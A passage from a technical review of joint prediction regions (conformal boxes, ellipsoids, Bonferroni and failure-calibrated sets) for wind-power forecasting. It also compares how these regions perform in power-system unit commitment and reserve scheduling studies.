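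Using the largest error as the score gives an exact guarantee with one threshold, but it needs a scale for each quantity. Without scales, all the intervals are equally wide, which is wasteful if some hours are much harder to forecast than others. If the forecaster estimates the scales from the calibration days, the new day is no longer exchangeable with them. One remedy is to use part of the calibration set for the scales and the rest for the threshold. Rousseau and Messoudi avoid this split by including the new day's possible error in the scales. For their simplest box, they take two neighbouring values from each quantity's sorted errors, near the 90% point for a 90% box. They divide by the lower value $L_h$ to compute the scores, which makes the scores as large as possible, and set the half-width to $q\,U_h$, using the upper value $U_h$. Both choices are conservative, so they preserve the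 guarantee, and they widen the box only slightly when $L_h$ and $U_h$ are close.

Rousseau and Messoudi tested their method on 29 datasets with 2 to 16 quantities to predict. They trained a random forest on 60% of each dataset, calibrated on 15% and tested on 25%, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. At a nominal 90%, the average joint coverage of the four kinds of box ranged from 87% to 95%. Random splitting makes the cases in these regression datasets exchangeable, so the good coverage confirms the theorem but doesn't show that the method works for time series. Some results fell short when a model predicted one quantity almost perfectly. In one dataset, coverage dropped to 79% for a variant that set the scale at the 80th percentile of the errors, because more than 80% of the errors for one quantity were exactly zero, which made its scale zero.

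The volumes differed mainly because of the scales used for each quantity. When house prices were predicted together with a second quantity in different units, a box with equal widths had about 900,000 times the area of one with separate scales. On a dataset of 14 water-quality measures, separate scales instead made the box about 10% wider per quantity than equal widths did. Splitting the calibration set made the boxes much wider when the set was small. With 50 to 60 calibration cases and 16 quantities, the split made the boxes 26% to 37% wider per quantity than Rousseau and Messoudi's box, but with 1,350 cases and eight quantities the difference was 2%.

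The study's smallest regions overall were unions of overlapping boxes. With more than 1,000 calibration cases, these unions were at most 1% narrower per quantity than the single box, because $L_h$ and $U_h$ nearly coincide and the union shrinks to that box. None of the methods in the study uses the correlation to exclude the corners of a box, so the study cannot show how boxes compare with ellipsoids.

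### Ellipsoids against Bonferroni boxes

He and Yang compare an ellipsoid with a box for forecasts of the next three and ten steps. For the ellipsoid, they divide each squared error by a rolling average of past squared errors at the same horizon, then average the results. They take its threshold from past cases with similar covariates. The box has a Bonferroni correction and uses one threshold for all cases at each horizon. Both methods use the same point forecasts.

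Each simulation has 5,000 observations, with the last 1,000 as test cases, and is repeated 100 times. The real data are hourly output from the Hackberry wind farm in Texas in 2019 and 2020 and hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with 2,000 test cases each. The nominal coverage is 90%.

| Data | Steps | Coverage, ellipsoid | Coverage, box | Root volume, ellipsoid | Root volume, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
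| Simulation, constant variance | 3 | 89.8% | 90.3% | 4.80 | 4.85 |
| Simulation, constant variance | 10 | 89.9% | 90.2% | 5.58 | 6.09 |
| Simulation, changing variance | 3 | 89.7% | 90.2% | 6.81 | 7.18 |
| Simulation, changing variance | 10 | 89.9% | 90.4% | 8.06 | 9.86 |
| Wind farm | 3 | 90.0% | 96.5% | 127 | 152 |
| Wind farm | 10 | 90.4% | 97.8% | 205 | 235 |
| Bicycle rentals | 3 | 90.2% | 92.3% | 2.35 | 2.65 |
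| Bicycle rentals | 10 | 89.5% | 90.8% | 3.93 | 3.99 |

*Results from He and Yang. Root volumes are averages, in MWh for the wind farm.*

The simulation with constant variance best isolates the effect of shape, because its errors are close to independent and normal and both regions have the right coverage. From geometry alone, the box should be 6% wider than the ellipsoid over three steps and 17% wider over ten. The measured differences were 1% and 9%, probably because the ellipsoid's rolling scales and local threshold are uncertain.

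The ellipsoid also benefits from its local threshold when the variance depends on the covariates. Over three steps, the box contained 93% of outcomes in three quarters of the covariate range and 82% in the most variable quarter, while the ellipsoid contained about 90% in all four. A box with a local threshold would presumably share this advantage, but He and Yang did not test one. Local thresholds can also produce a few enormous regions. In a simulation with a nonlinear process, such regions raised the ellipsoid's average root volume over three steps to 113, against 39 for the box, although its median was smaller, at 32.

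On the wind data, the box is 20% wider than the ellipsoid over three steps and 15% wider over ten, but it contains far more than 90% of outcomes. If errors were independent and normal, reducing coverage from 96.5% to 90% would narrow a three-step box by a factor of 1.19, and reducing it from 97.8% to 90% would narrow a ten-step box by a factor of 1.20. Correlated errors would allow more narrowing. At equal coverage, the box would therefore probably have been about as wide as the ellipsoid over three steps and slightly narrower over ten.

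The Bonferroni correction explains only part of the excess coverage. For one-step-ahead forecasts, which need no correction, plain split conformal intervals already contained 92.3% of outcomes. This suggests that errors were smaller in the test period than in the history used to set the thresholds.

The ellipsoid has no large advantage on the wind data because its score ignores the correlation between horizons, so its axes are parallel to the coordinate axes, like the sides of the box. In the 12-hour example from the theory section, where neighbouring hours have a correlation of 0.9, a calibrated ellipsoid of this kind has a root volume of about 5.3, compared with at most 4.8 for the best box and 2.1 for the ellipsoid with the correct covariance matrix.

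Calibration would bring all three regions to 90% coverage, but it would not make the first ellipsoid smaller than the box. Whether an ellipsoid or a box is smaller after calibration depends on how well the score matches the dependence between the errors. An ellipsoid can be much better if the forecaster has enough past days to estimate the correlation, but otherwise a box may be better.

### What time-series foundation models provide

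Forecasters increasingly start from time-series foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many series and able to forecast a new one without retraining. Whether these models can supply a joint region depends on the form of their output. Perez-Diaz and colleagues classified 53 models, published up to October 2025, by the richest output each produces as published.

| Output | Models | What a joint band requires |
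|---|---|---|
| One value per step | 28 | Calibration on past errors |
| Quantiles per step | 7 | A copula, a Bonferroni or Šidák correction, or calibration |
| A parametric distribution per step | 7 | A copula, a Bonferroni or Šidák correction, or calibration |
| Sampled trajectories | 11 | Counting, then a check on held-out data |

The quantile and parametric models give only marginal forecasts, which do not determine the joint coverage of a band. If a quantile model covers only the levels from 10% to 90%, as in an example that Perez-Diaz and colleagues use, the forecaster would also have to extrapolate to get the 0.21% and 99.79% quantiles that a Bonferroni box for 24 hours needs.

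Calibration avoids both difficulties. For a quantile model, the forecaster can take the marginal interval from $L_h$ to $U_h$ with width $w_h = U_h - L_h$ and use the score

$$\max_h \max\left(\frac{L_h - x_h}{w_h},\ \frac{x_h - U_h}{w_h}\right).$$

The joint box then extends each interval by $q\,w_h$ on both sides. If the model gives 80% intervals for 24 independent normal errors, a 90% joint box needs $q \approx 0.61$, so each interval becomes a little more than twice as wide. Hours with wider intervals in the model's forecast still have wider intervals in the box, and skewed intervals stay skewed in the same direction. Past days determine the amount of widening. The held-out days must also be absent from the model's pretraining data, since otherwise its errors on them would be too small.

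Trajectories contain the dependence between steps, but some newer models don't produce them. The original Chronos generated trajectories, while its successors Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 give quantiles, which their developers found more accurate and much faster to compute. Perez-Diaz and colleagues acknowledge that many models could produce a richer output than the published version does, so their survey understates how many could supply trajectories. For example, a model that gives a distribution for each step can generate a trajectory by drawing a value for the first hour, feeding it back as input and repeating this for each later hour.

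### Training a network to produce the band

Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026), in *The Simulacrum*, build the joint requirement into the training of a neural network. They simulate series of 12 to 64 observations from autoregressive processes with random coefficients and normal shocks, where each value depends on the previous five. The network takes a series as input and outputs limits for its future path. Training for one quantile ordinarily uses the pinball loss, which at the 95% level is 0.95 per unit when the outcome is above the limit and 0.05 per unit when it is below. For a joint band, they instead train on the largest pinball loss across all forecast steps.

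On simulated series, intervals with nominal 95% coverage at each step contained the whole path only about 75.5% of the time. The joint bands from the network trained to produce them contained it 95% of the time.

The loss does not guarantee this result. Suppose the band has only upper limits and the largest loss is taken separately for each path. Raising all the limits by a small amount then reduces a path's loss if its largest term comes from a step above its limit, and increases it otherwise. At the best limits, the first case has a probability of exactly 5%. But a path that rises only slightly above one limit may have its largest loss at another step, where it is far below the limit, so paths leave the band more than 5% of the time. For 24 independent normal errors, the best limits under this loss would contain the whole path only about 90% of the time. The effect was evidently small for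 the series that Montero-Manso and Scharth simulated, but it could matter for longer horizons or weaker dependence.

The 95% is also an average over the simulated processes, so coverage may be higher or lower for a particular process. Montero-Manso and Scharth show how to penalise such differences for single quantiles, and suggest smooth approximations that would extend the penalty to joint bands. They report joint coverage only for simulated series with normal shocks and rules that never change. A forecaster using such a network for a wind farm could take its limits as the starting intervals for a score, as with any other model, and set the final width from held-out days.

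## Experiments that use the regions to run a power system

A power-system operator judges a forecast by whether it leads to a schedule that is cheap and still works when the wind differs from the forecast. Coverage and volume do not directly measure either quality, so researchers have put scenarios and regions into scheduling models and compared the costs and failures.

Most of these models solve the unit commitment problem, which means deciding a day ahead which power stations to run in each hour. A running station burns fuel even when nobody needs its output. The operator also pays stations to hold reserves, which are capacity kept free to raise or lower output when the forecast is wrong.

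Stochastic programming makes one set of on/off decisions for all scenarios and a separate set of output levels for each, so each added scenario enlarges the problem by a full day's output levels and limits. *Risk-Aware Security-Constrained Unit Commitment* (2023) reports that such a problem was difficult to solve with only 10 scenarios. *Learning to Solve Two-Stage Stochastic Unit Commitment Problems with Quality Guarantees* (2026) notes that representing wind and solar power accurately can take more scenarios than commercial solvers can handle in the time a day-ahead market allows.

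Robust optimisation avoids this growth because the size of its problem depends on the shape of the region, not on the number of scenarios used to build it. Boxes and polyhedra both keep a linear problem linear. The shape also affects how much reserve the operator has to buy.

### Two wind farms whose errors partly cancel

Suppose two wind farms have normal forecast errors with a standard deviation of 10 MW each and a correlation of −0.6. The operator must hold enough reserve to cover the largest total error in a region with 95% joint coverage.

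| Region | Reserve, correlation −0.6 | Reserve, correlation +0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint box (Šidák) | 44.7 MW | 44.7 MW |
| Ellipsoid | 21.9 MW | 43.8 MW |
| 95% interval for the total error alone | 17.5 MW | 35.1 MW |

*Reserve needed in each direction.*

When the two farms' errors are negatively correlated, they partly cancel, and the total error has a standard deviation of only 8.9 MW. An operator who uses the box must still prepare for both farms falling 22 MW short at once, because the box doesn't account for the correlation. That total shortfall of 44 MW is five standard deviations from the forecast. With a new schedule every 15 minutes, it would occur about once a century.

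Neighbouring farms share the same weather, so their errors are usually positively correlated, and the ellipsoid then saves almost no reserve. It can still help with the network, because if two farms are at opposite ends of a power line, the flow on the line depends on the difference between their errors. With a correlation of +0.6, the largest difference is 21.9 MW in the ellipsoid and 44.7 MW in the box.

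### Why a schedule can work outside its region

The example also shows why the reliability of a schedule can exceed the coverage of its region. With 21.9 MW of reserve, the operator can handle every pair of errors that adds up to no more than 21.9 MW in either direction. These pairs form a long strip that contains the whole ellipse and covers 98.6% of outcomes, compared with 95% for the ellipse.

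An operator who wants 95% reliability could use an ellipse that contains only 85% of outcomes, and would need 17.5 MW of reserve instead of the 21.9 MW needed for an ellipse with 95% coverage. The difference grows with the number of dimensions. For a 24-hour schedule with a single linear limit, such as a limit on the day's total error, an ellipsoid that contains about one day in a million gives 95% reliability, while an ellipsoid with 95% coverage would require three times as much reserve.

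Real schedules have many limits, and they can handle only the forecast errors that lie within every limit's strip. This makes the gap between coverage and reliability smaller and hard to calculate in advance, but an operator can measure it on past data.

### Setting the size by counting operating failures

In *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations*, Stratigakos, Wen and colleagues (2026) set the size of a region by counting how often the resulting schedule fails. Their model schedules energy and reserves 15 minutes ahead on a network, using the standard linear approximation of power flows. The schedule fixes in advance what share of any wind forecast error each generator covers. A case is a failure if the actual error breaks any reserve or line limit. Reliability is the share of cases without a failure.

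The regions have one dimension per wind farm, so they represent dependence between farms, not between hours. Two neural networks predict the centre of the region and a triangular matrix that scales and tilts it. Their inputs are the last three production measurements and an earlier hourly forecast. The study compares an ellipsoid, $P^1$, $P^\infty$ and a combined polyhedron, which limits the sum of the $P^1$ and $P^\infty$ measures. It excludes any part of a region below zero or above full capacity.

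For a given shape, the calibration has four steps.

1. Fix a grid of 40 sizes, starting at zero, where the region contains only the point forecast.
2. For each size and each of 1,500 held-out cases, build the region, compute the schedule and check whether the actual error breaks a limit. This takes 60,000 scheduling problems, which a computer can solve in parallel.
3. Count a case as a failure at a given size if the schedule fails at that size or at any larger one.
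4. Choose the smallest size with few enough failures. For a reliability target of 95%, that is at most 74 of the 1,500 cases.

Split conformal calibration at 95% also allows 74 of 1,500 cases, but it counts outcomes outside the region rather than schedule failures. A schedule cannot fail when the outcome is inside its region, so at any given size step 4 counts no more cases than conformal calibration does. The size that step 4 selects is therefore no larger than the conformal one, except for rounding up to the grid.

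Step 3 is necessary because a larger region does not always give a safer schedule. A larger region changes which generators provide the reserves, so the new schedule may overload a line in an outcome that the old one could handle. With this correction, the average failure rate is at most 5% if the cases are exchangeable and a feasible schedule exists for every region on the grid. Neither condition held exactly in the experiments. Successive 15-minute periods are not exchangeable, and on the larger network a few cases with large regions had no feasible schedule, so the model relaxed the limits there at a high penalty.

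### Results on two networks

Stratigakos and colleagues tested the method on a 5-bus network with two wind farms and on the IEEE RTS-GMLC system, a standard test grid with 73 buses, 120 lines and four wind farms. A bus is a point where lines, generators or consumers connect. The wind data came from the first five months of 2020, with about 4,400 periods (46 days) used for testing. The table gives the results for a 95% target.

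| Network | Shape | Reliability, size set by failures | Cost | Reliability, size set by coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-bus | Ellipsoid | 95.5% | $165.12 | 97.6% | $166.83 |
| 5-bus | $P^1$ | 96.6% | $166.55 | 97.5% | $167.81 |
| 5-bus | $P^\infty$ | 96.7% | $166.12 | 98.2% | $168.07 |
| 5-bus | Combined | 95.7% | $165.49 | 97.1% | $166.54 |
| RTS-GMLC | Ellipsoid | 94.4% | $44,810 | 96.0% | $47,910 |
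| RTS-GMLC | $P^1$ | 96.9% | $47,050 | 98.0% | $48,430 |
| RTS-GMLC | $P^\infty$ | 97.4% | $59,650 | 97.1% | $64,960 |
| RTS-GMLC | Combined | 96.2% | $45,350 | 98.5% | $47,940 |

*Average cost per 15-minute period. Results from Stratigakos and colleagues.*

On the 5-bus network, sizing the regions by coverage put reliability an average of 8.5 percentage points above the target, across six targets from 70% to 95%. Sizing them by failures reduced that gap to 4.0 points. On the larger network, it reduced the average distance from the target from 12.0 to 6.8 points. Coverage-based regions cost about 0.7% more than failure-based ones on the 5-bus network and 5% more on the larger one.

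Most of that saving comes from accepting lower reliability. For a given shape, the two criteria give regions that differ only in size. On the larger network, the ellipsoid with 70% nominal coverage had a reliability of 90.0% at a cost of $43,060, while the ellipsoid calibrated for 90% reliability achieved 89.9% at $43,270. An operator could therefore have done just as well with the coverage criterion at the right nominal level. That level differs between networks, and on the 5-bus network an ellipsoid needed a nominal coverage of a little over 80% to reach 90% reliability. Counting failures finds the right level for each network without trial and error.

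The study also replaced the matrix that the network predicts for each case (the contextual transformation) with one fixed matrix, the covariance of past errors. Under the failure criterion, the predicted matrix brought reliability closer to its target than the fixed one did by only 1.3 points on the 5-bus network and 0.5 on the larger one. Stratigakos and colleagues conclude that the calibration criterion mattered more than the contextual transformation. This holds for how closely reliability followed its target, but not always for cost. For $P^\infty$ on the larger network at the 95% target, the predicted matrix made the schedule 18% more expensive than the fixed one ($59,650 against $50,470) with almost the same reliability, while changing the calibration criterion changed the cost by 9%.

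The only joint box with sides parallel to the axes came from a different method, end-to-end training, in which a neural network adjusts the region to reduce operating cost plus a penalty for failures. On the 5-bus system, this box had a reliability of 98.6% for a target of 70%, and operation cost $168.14 per period. The box was far larger than the target required, but tilted $P^\infty$ regions with a reliability of 98.2% cost almost the same, $168.07. At least with two farms, the box was therefore about as cheap as a tilted region of similar reliability. Its high cost is evidence against the way end-to-end training set its size, but only weak evidence against boxes in general.

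### Scenarios compared with intervals

Older comparisons concern unit commitment over a day, where the dependence between hours matters. Wu, Shahidehpour and Li (2012), in *Comparison of scenario-based and interval optimization approaches to stochastic SCUC*, scheduled a 6-bus network and a modified 118-bus network with uncertain wind power. The scenario schedules changed little with the number of scenarios. The interval schedules took less time to compute than the scenario schedules, but the best schedule was very sensitive to the interval width.

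An interval schedule minimises the cost of running the system under the central forecast and guarantees that the committed stations could also follow the lower and upper limits of an interval at each hour. The limits are marginal, and the original method also requires the stations to be able to cope with wind power jumping from one limit to the other within an hour, however unlikely that is.

Dvorkin, Wang and colleagues, in *Comparison of Scenario Reduction Techniques for the Stochastic Unit Commitment*, found the same sensitivity on a 24-bus network where wind supplied 20% of daily energy. They computed day-ahead schedules and simulated each over at least 1,000 days. When wind power peaked at the same time as demand, the narrowest intervals, which left out the most extreme 30% of scenario values at each hour, gave the cheapest schedule, at $587,800 a day compared with $590,400 for the best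 scenario schedule. When wind power peaked at night, the schedule from the same intervals cost $685,300, or 3% more than the best scenario schedule. In both cases, schedules from intervals that left out 10% of values cost within 0.5% of the scenario schedules from the best reduction method. These interval schedules took at most 94 seconds to compute, while schedules with 40 scenarios took between 27 minutes and more than two hours.

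Increasing the number of scenarios from 20 to 40 made the schedules slightly more expensive with every scenario-selection method. This may be because the scenarios and the simulated days came from different distributions. Dvorkin and colleagues simulated the days from normal and skew-Laplace distributions, while machine-learning models generated the scenarios. If both came from the same distribution, more scenarios should lower the average cost.

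The most informative comparison is by Pandžić, Dvorkin and colleagues (2015), in *Toward Cost-Efficient and Reliable Unit Commitment Under Uncertainty*. They ran 20 cases on the IEEE RTS-96 test grid with 19 wind farms, combining two sets of generators, two daily wind profiles and five shares of wind energy between 10% and 50%. The scenario schedule used 10 scenarios selected from 1,000. The interval and robust schedules used the 5% and 95% quantiles of all 1,000 scenarios at each hour, which are the limits of marginal 90% intervals. A variant of the interval schedule kept these limits but replaced the jump from one limit to the other with the largest hourly change in any scenario.

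| Schedule | Extra cost over scenarios, average | Extra cost, worst case | Reduction in computing time, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals with full jumps | 11.8% | 39% | 41% |
| Intervals with realistic hourly changes | 2.0% | 4.8% | 53% |
| Robust, all farms at their worst | 3.5% | 8.3% | 93% |

The two interval schedules have the same limits and objective, so the difference between 11.8% and 2.0% measures the cost of preparing for extreme jumps between hours. Most of the original method's cost came from preparing for these jumps, which lie at the corners of the box, and relatively little came from the width of the intervals.

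The robust schedule and the interval schedule with full jumps never cut off consumers in about 2,000 simulated days per schedule, even though the region consists of 456 marginal 90% intervals (19 farms over 24 hours), which would hardly ever all hold at once. The schedules still worked when outcomes fell outside the region because errors at different farms partly cancel, and because the simulated operator could adjust output and start more stations during the day. The scenario schedule cut off some consumers in most cases, but it was still the cheapest after the model charged $10 for each kilowatt-hour of demand not served.

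Pandžić and colleagues also limited how many farms could deviate from their forecasts at the same time, which removes corners from the robust region. Costs were lowest with a limit of 8 of the 19 farms. Even with that limit, the robust schedule was cheaper than the interval schedule with realistic changes in only two of the 20 cases, and nobody knows the best limit before running the simulations.

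### A box around scenarios with a guaranteed violation rate

None of the interval schedules above comes with a guarantee. Margellos, Goulart and Lygeros (2014), in *On the Road Between Robust Optimization and the Scenario Approach*, proposed a method that gives one. The planner draws $S$ scenarios and computes a robust schedule for their bounding box. If all $D$ intervals come from one linear program, the required number of scenarios is

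$$S \ge \frac{1}{1-p}\,\frac{e}{e-1}\left(2D - 1 + \ln\frac{1}{\beta}\right),$$

where $p$ is the coverage and $\beta$ is the accepted probability of drawing a set of scenarios whose box falls short of it. For 24 hours, $p = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the bracket is $47 + 4.6 = 51.6$. Multiplying by $e/(e-1) \approx 1.582$ and dividing by 0.1 gives 816.4, so the planner needs 817 scenarios.

The formula gives an upper bound on the number of scenarios needed. The exact condition is that a binomial variable with $S$ trials and success probability $1-p$ falls below $2D$ with probability at most $\beta$. Solving this condition directly gives about 650 scenarios. The bounding-box limit in the section on regions needed 479 scenarios for 90% coverage on average over scenario sets. The additional 170 or so give 99% confidence that the particular set the planner has drawn reaches that coverage. Computing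 each hour's interval separately, with the permitted miss rate and $\beta$ divided equally among the hours, would require 3,335 scenarios.

The alternative is the standard scenario approach, which imposes the limits at each sampled scenario. It needs more scenarios as the number of decisions grows, so a schedule with 1,000 decision variables would need almost 16,000 for the same guarantee. It also requires a convex problem, and on/off decisions make the problem nonconvex. The box guarantee holds for any schedule that is feasible throughout the box, whether or not the problem is convex. This made the box approach attractive for scheduling, and *A Probabilistic Framework for Reserve Scheduling and Security Assessment of Systems* (Vrakopoulou, Margellos and colleagues, 2013) applied it to day-ahead dispatch and reserves with wind power. *Stochastic unit commitment and reserve scheduling* (Margellos,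 Rostampour and colleagues) also gives probabilistic guarantees in advance for unit commitment.

Covering the corners of the box again raises the cost. Margellos and colleagues tested the box on artificial problems with one to five uncertain quantities and up to 19 constraints. They permitted a violation rate of 20%, and the observed rate was always lower. With one uncertain quantity, the box could cost less than the scenario approach, but its relative cost rose with each additional quantity, and with five its average cost was 100% higher. They could reduce the cost by removing the scenarios on the faces of the box that raised it most and adjusting the guarantee to account for the removals. The box method was faster in every test.

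These problems had independent normal uncertainties. Real hourly errors are correlated, which would make the corners of a box even less likely, so the box could add more cost in a 24-hour schedule. It could also add much less if few of the schedule's limits depend on the corners.

### How much depends on the test system

The ranking of shapes may not hold on a national grid with thousands of buses and hundreds of wind farms. At the 95% target, with region sizes set by failures, the $P^\infty$ schedule cost 0.6% more than the ellipsoid schedule on the 5-bus network and 33% more on RTS-GMLC. RTS-GMLC has more wind farms, and only its fast gas turbines provided reserves. The study does not show which of these differences widened the gap.

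The extra cost of a cautious schedule also depends on wind's share of the energy supply. In the study by Pandžić and colleagues, the interval schedule with full jumps cost at most 2.0% more than the scenario schedule when wind supplied 10% of energy, and at most 5.0% more at 20%. The 39% figure came from a higher wind share. The solver stopped when a schedule was within 1% of the best possible cost, so small differences between methods may be due to the solver.

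Assumed prices can also change the comparison. Dvorkin and colleagues charged $5 for each kilowatt-hour of demand not served, half what Pandžić and colleagues charged, and a low charge favours schedules that accept occasional shortages. Stratigakos and colleagues left out the cost of failures, so their results show what each level of reliability costs but not which level an operator should choose.

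The RTS-96 study simulated its days using normally distributed errors with a covariance matrix from past data, so they included no change of weather model, no storm that shuts down turbines across a region and no season unlike the past. Stratigakos and colleagues tested on 46 days of real wind data, but all the days came from the first half of one year, and the model was given the exact demand.

None of these experiments compared a joint box or an ellipsoid with calibrated coverage over 24 hours against scenarios from the same forecast, which is the comparison that matters most for a day-ahead forecast. The interval studies used marginal limits for each hour, and the regions of Stratigakos and colleagues covered several farms in a single 15-minute period. Extending those regions to four farms over 24 hours would mean 96 dimensions and a matrix with 4,656 entries for each forecast, compared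 with 10 in their test. To avoid this, they suggest dependence models with fewer parameters.
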